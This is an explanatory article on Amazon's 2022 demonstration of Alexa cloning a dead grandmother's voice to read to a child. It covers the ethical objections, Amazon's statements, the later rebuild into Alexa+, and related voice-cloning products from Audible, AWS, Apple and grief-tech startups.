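None of this research deals with young children. Li and Lan's youngest interviewee was 17. Higginbotham (2022), in *Let's ask a teen about Amazon's really odd idea for Alexa*, asked a 15-year-old, the writer's own child, about hearing the voice of a parent who had died or was traveling. "But I'd know it wasn't you," the teenager replied. A much younger child might not be so sure. In the video, Alexa doesn't tell the boy that the voice he is about to hear is a copy.

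### A loved voice and a company's device

Higginbotham's teenager had first asked, "Is this about money?" Prasad had linked the voice to customers' trust in Alexa. A grandmother earns a child's trust over years, and a copy of her voice transfers some of that trust to a retailer's device. A family might be less suspicious of a shopping suggestion in her voice than of the same suggestion in Alexa's standard voice. The demonstration didn't involve selling, but Prasad's argument makes the concern reasonable.

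Charging for remembrance isn't wrong in itself. People pay for headstones and photo albums, and the price doesn't make the comfort false. But buyers keep an album, while a voice on Alexa would presumably last only as long as Amazon supported it. Li and Lan, drawing on earlier research, warn that profit-driven services for the bereaved may conflict with their users' well-being. A company that benefits from frequent use has little reason to encourage mourners to use its product less.

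Higginbotham wasn't sure that Amazon had a commercial plan. Engineers might have become excited and misjudged the public, reporters might have exaggerated a careless remark, or Amazon might have been testing whether people were ready for the idea. Higginbotham thought that using a dead grandmother's voice was a terrible way to sell more celebrity voices, if that was the aim. Amazon left the clip out of its own highlights, which fits a misjudgment somewhat better than a deliberate test.

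### Prasad's qualification

Amazon said little in reply. A spokesperson told Mellor that the presentation drew on "exploratory" text-to-speech research. The company declined to tell Quaglia how the feature worked or who would have access to it.

Prasad told Bloomberg at the conference, "It's not about people who aren't with you anymore." He said a parent who wanted a child to hear Grandma's voice could use the feature "if she is not available," and added, "Personally I would want that."

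The boy's request in the video fits this reading, but Prasad had talked about bereavement immediately before playing the clip, so the audience could hardly have thought the grandmother was merely busy. Bloomberg described the interview as walking the presentation back "a bit," and paraphrased Prasad as saying that simulating the dead wasn't the service's primary purpose. That paraphrase is easier to reconcile with the keynote than his actual words, which seem to rule out simulating the dead altogether.

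Amazon could have met some of the objections by limiting the feature to living people. A living grandmother can agree to the copy, choose the books, and withdraw her permission. She can also record the chapter herself or read it over the phone, which makes the synthetic version less necessary. The limit would do nothing about impersonation, since fraudsters mostly want to imitate the living, and little about a company using a relative's voice to win trust.

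Some living people would benefit far more from voice cloning than a family with a grandmother abroad would. About 2 million people in the United States rely on communication aids because of illness or injury, according to Popular Science, which also gives an estimate that 97 million people worldwide could benefit from them. Many of these aids speak in a generic voice. Someone who uses a clone of their own voice has agreed to it and chooses what it says, so the objections about consent and false quotation do not apply.

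A method that works from a short sample is especially valuable here, because people often don't think of saving their voice until it has begun to fail. Around 2018 VocalID, a company that makes voices for people who can't speak, needed several hundred recorded sentences. The British company Sonantic rebuilt the actor Val Kilmer's voice after his surgery for throat cancer, but it could use footage from his film career. Someone with only a few old voicemails would have much more to gain than Kilmer from a method that needs a minute of audio.

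## What became of the feature

By December 2026, there was no sign that Amazon had released the feature or announced its cancellation. Amazon's known statements about it all date from the summer of 2022.

### What Amazon said that summer

Prasad told reporters that engineers were still improving the feature and declined to say when Amazon might release it, according to Digital Trends. The spokesperson who described the research to Mellor as "exploratory" added, without promising customers anything, "We've learned to produce a high-quality voice with far less data" than studio recording requires.

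A few weeks later, in an email to Fast Company Middle East, an Amazon spokesperson called personalizing Alexa's voice "a highly desired feature by our customers" and said the company was still improving "the fundamental science" behind the demonstration. Amazon was also exploring possible uses, the spokesperson said, "with necessary guardrails to avoid any potential misuse." The spokesperson didn't describe the guardrails in the email, and the company wouldn't say when voice cloning would be available to the public or outside developers.

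The email also dropped the keynote's theme, mentioning "delightful experiences" but not grief, memory or grandmothers. The demand Amazon mentioned for personalized voices doesn't show that many people wanted to hear a dead relative, since customers may have wanted a film star's voice or their own. The magazine suggested a gentler use, which was to replace Alexa's voice with a parent's or grandparent's in Reading Sidekick, an Alexa feature that lets children take turns reading with the assistant.

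No later statement about the feature from Amazon, Prasad or the company's devices division has come to light.

### Alexa is rebuilt

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the demonstration, and Amazon wasn't ready for it. *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024) draws on interviews with more than a dozen former employees who had worked on AI for Alexa. They described the assistant as a collection of small machine learning models and thousands of hand-written rules, with nothing like ChatGPT's conversational ability. Executives spent the Christmas period urging staff to find generative AI products for customers, and projects that didn't use generative AI lost their priority overnight.

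In September 2023 David Limp, then head of Amazon's devices business, demonstrated an Alexa built on a large language model. It spoke more naturally than the old one and could sound joyful about a football team. Amazon said a free preview would soon be available in the United States, but the new Alexa didn't reach wide release. One former employee told Goldman that it had failed the company's "go/no-go criteria." Fortune (2024) later obtained internal documents with at least three target dates in 2024 for announcing the new assistant, all of which Amazon missed. The company called the former employees' information "dated" and denied that Alexa had lost priority to other AI projects.

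Amazon announced the rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, on 26 February 2025. It runs on language models from Amazon's Nova family and from the AI company Anthropic, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free for All Prime Members, Expands Access for Non-Members* (2025). General release in the United States took another year. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Makes Alexa Even Better & More Customizable*, which covers the personality styles Amazon launched in February 2026, says that Alexa+ had "recently" become widely available to US users. By July 2026, all customers in Canada had it too, and eight other countries had early access, according to an updated version of Amazon's announcement (Amazon, 2025).

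Prasad, the feature's best-known advocate, who had told Bloomberg that he would personally want it, had moved on by then. He was running the whole Alexa business by 2023, according to GeekWire, and shortly before Limp's demonstration he took charge of Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. Goldman (2025), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*, reported that he would leave at the end of that year. In a memo to employees, which Amazon published, Jassy thanked Prasad for his part in building Alexa and the Nova models and didn't mention copied voices. Prasad became chief executive of the robot maker Boston Dynamics on 7 October 2026, according to The Pioneer's *Indian-origin AI executive Rohit Prasad named Boston Dynamics CEO* (2026).

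### The voices customers can choose

Alexa+ customers choose from a list of preset voices. According to Amazon's help page *Change Alexa's Voice*, they can say "change your voice" or open the Alexa app, select a device and pick a voice. None of the steps involves a recording. Children with an Amazon Kids+ subscription can also have animal voices.

Amazon's *Personalize Alexa's Voice Responses* describes all the Alexa+ voices as "enhanced versions of the original Alexa." The one closest to the old standard voice is labeled "Feminine 2, relaxed." Customers can also change the speaking speed or have Alexa whisper back when they whisper.

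*Amazon donne enfin un nouveau ton à Alexa* (2026), from the French site Begeek, reports that Alexa has up to eight voices, depending on the country, and that its three celebrity voices are no longer available, although Prasad had announced a far cheaper way to make such voices.

Amazon has instead worked on Alexa's manner. On 25 February 2026, it introduced three personality styles, Brief, Chill and Sweet (Android Authority, *You can now set Alexa Plus to get right to the point*, 2026). It later added Sassy, which swears (with the profanity censored) and doesn't work when Amazon Kids is on. Amazon says each style combines settings on five scales: expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humor. Any style can be used with any of the eight voices. The styles change how Alexa talks without imitating anyone. This is almost the reverse of the grandmother's voice, since Amazon's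 published method copied how a person sounded but not the way she talked.

Customers seem to care which voice they hear. A columnist for ArcaMax found that everyone they knew who had switched to Alexa+ remarked on the faster, perkier default voice, and that most wanted the old one back. This is only an informal sample, and the voice people missed was Alexa's own rather than a relative's.

A family can already give Alexa+ documents, emails, photos and messages about a grandmother, and the assistant can remember family recipes. It could use the preset voice "Feminine 2, relaxed" to read out the steps while a grandson makes her soup.

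The nearest thing to the bedtime scene is a feature for Amazon Kids+ subscribers, described in Amazon's *About Stories with Alexa*. A child says "I want a story" and can then make up a new one with Alexa or listen to one from Audible, Amazon's audiobook company. In October 2026 Amazon announced a bedside clock and a new children's Echo Dot, the successor to the panda-faced speaker in the video. The announcement focuses mainly on screens, clock faces and cameras, not new voices (Amazon, 2026).

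Help pages are good evidence of what an ordinary customer can do, but they wouldn't cover a trial with a few households or a project still in the laboratory.

### Copied voices elsewhere

Amazon later copied real people's voices to read books aloud, though not on Alexa. In September 2024 Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, invited a small group of narrators to try AI replicas of their own voices (Publishers Weekly, 2024). A narrator submits a sample recording to ACX, Audible's marketplace for audiobook production, and can then use the replica to audition for books of their choice. If a book's rights holder picks that narrator, the software reads the text, and the narrator corrects its pronunciation and pacing.

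The trial was still running in July 2025, when ACX's *Now in Beta* (2025) set out new pay terms. Narrators had at first received only royalties, but could now earn a fee for each finished hour of audio, or a fee plus a share of royalties. Rights holders could also offer work to a narrator without an audition.

In Audible's program, living narrators choose to take part, supply the recording, check the result and get paid. Prasad's video contained no sign that the grandmother had done any of this. The program shows that Amazon was willing to release voice cloning when the speaker could take part, and that it considered reading books aloud a suitable use for a cloned voice.

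Amazon's cloud division was more cautious with Nova Sonic, a model that lets developers build applications that hold spoken conversations. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova Sonic, a new speech-to-speech model* (2025) says the model has built-in content moderation and watermarking. An audio watermark is a hidden signal that lets software recognize synthetic speech later. It can help an investigator who has a copy of the audio, but it won't warn a grandparent who answers the phone. The first version has 11 preset voices, which AWS's *Voices available for Amazon Nova Sonic* lists under names such as Tiffany and Matthew.

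Other companies have sold families products that copy a person's voice, and most require that person's cooperation. Parents have to read a script to the Coemo, a Japanese speaker for children. Apple brought Personal Voice to the iPhone in 2023, mainly for people at risk of losing their speech. It copies the user's own voice, originally from about 15 minutes of reading aloud. The phone selects the phrases, so it would be hard to complete the recording using only someone else's old voicemails.

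Companies that recreate the dead can't ask them to read anything aloud. HereAfter AI, a startup already operating in 2022, makes a chatbot of a customer's late relative from a wide range of information and records, according to *Alexa Deepfakes Deceased Grandmother’s Voice to Read to a Child*. The article also says the makers of the Netflix series on Andy Warhol avoided a controversy like the one over the Bourdain documentary by getting the Andy Warhol Foundation's approval before using his synthetic voice. Most families have no such foundation, so the decision falls to the surviving relatives, who may disagree.

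Amazon, which has more than 600 million Alexa devices in use, has left the market for simulating dead people to much smaller startups. In July 2026 CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* described companies that build these simulations from a person's emails, photos and voice recordings. Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026) called this a growing market and included an interview with Jack Manning, a doctoral student at the University of Colorado Boulder, whose study of people using such simulations had positive results.

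### Why it may never have appeared

Amazon is not known to have given a reason, so any explanation has to be based on the timing and what the company did instead.

The hostile reaction is an obvious possible explanation for the feature's absence. Prasad soon played down the connection with the dead, Amazon left the clip out of its own highlights, and the spokesperson's email that summer avoided the subject of bereavement. But the spokesperson wrote that email after the bad headlines and still said that work was continuing. The reaction may well have ended the idea of selling Alexa as a way to remember the dead, but it doesn't explain why a living parent who travels for work still can't have an Echo speak in their voice.

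Of the likely reasons, Amazon itself raised only misuse, when it promised guardrails. The danger was already real by 2022. Fast Company Middle East reported that in 2020 thieves used an artificial voice to persuade a bank manager in Hong Kong to release $400,000. Amazon's later products also suggest that it worried about copying people without permission, since Audible clones only narrators who volunteer and Nova Sonic came with preset voices. A household feature would be much harder to police than a small group of professionals. Still, Amazon could have offered a version that required a living relative to read a few random sentences aloud, as Apple does, but it hasn't.

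Of the possible explanations for Amazon's silence about the feature, the rebuilding of Alexa fits the timing best. Within six months of the demonstration, executives wanted everyone working on generative AI. A former employee who had since hired several people from the Alexa team told Goldman that they were frustrated because other work was on hold until the new assistant launched. The division was also reportedly losing billions of dollars a year, which probably made it harder to justify a feature with no obvious income. However, the former employees were describing Alexa's projects in general, and a system that produces new speech could reasonably count as generative AI, so work on the voice feature may have continued. The rebuilding also explains the silence up to 2025 better than the silence since, because Amazon had time to create four personalities for Alexa+ after its release.

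Amazon may never have scheduled a product. It has a record of showing Alexa features well before they are ready. In September 2023 it promised an imminent preview and then missed one date after another. In June 2022 it promised less, giving the voice feature no name or date. The terms "exploratory" and "fundamental science" describe research that may lead nowhere. Prasad presented the video as a preview of something Amazon was working on, and the spokesperson said customers wanted it, but Amazon could have wanted to sell the feature without ever setting a launch date.

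This seems the most likely explanation, especially combined with the rebuilding, because executives can easily drop an unscheduled project when they want its staff for something else. It is still an inference, and an internal roadmap or an account from someone on the speech team in Gdansk could disprove it.
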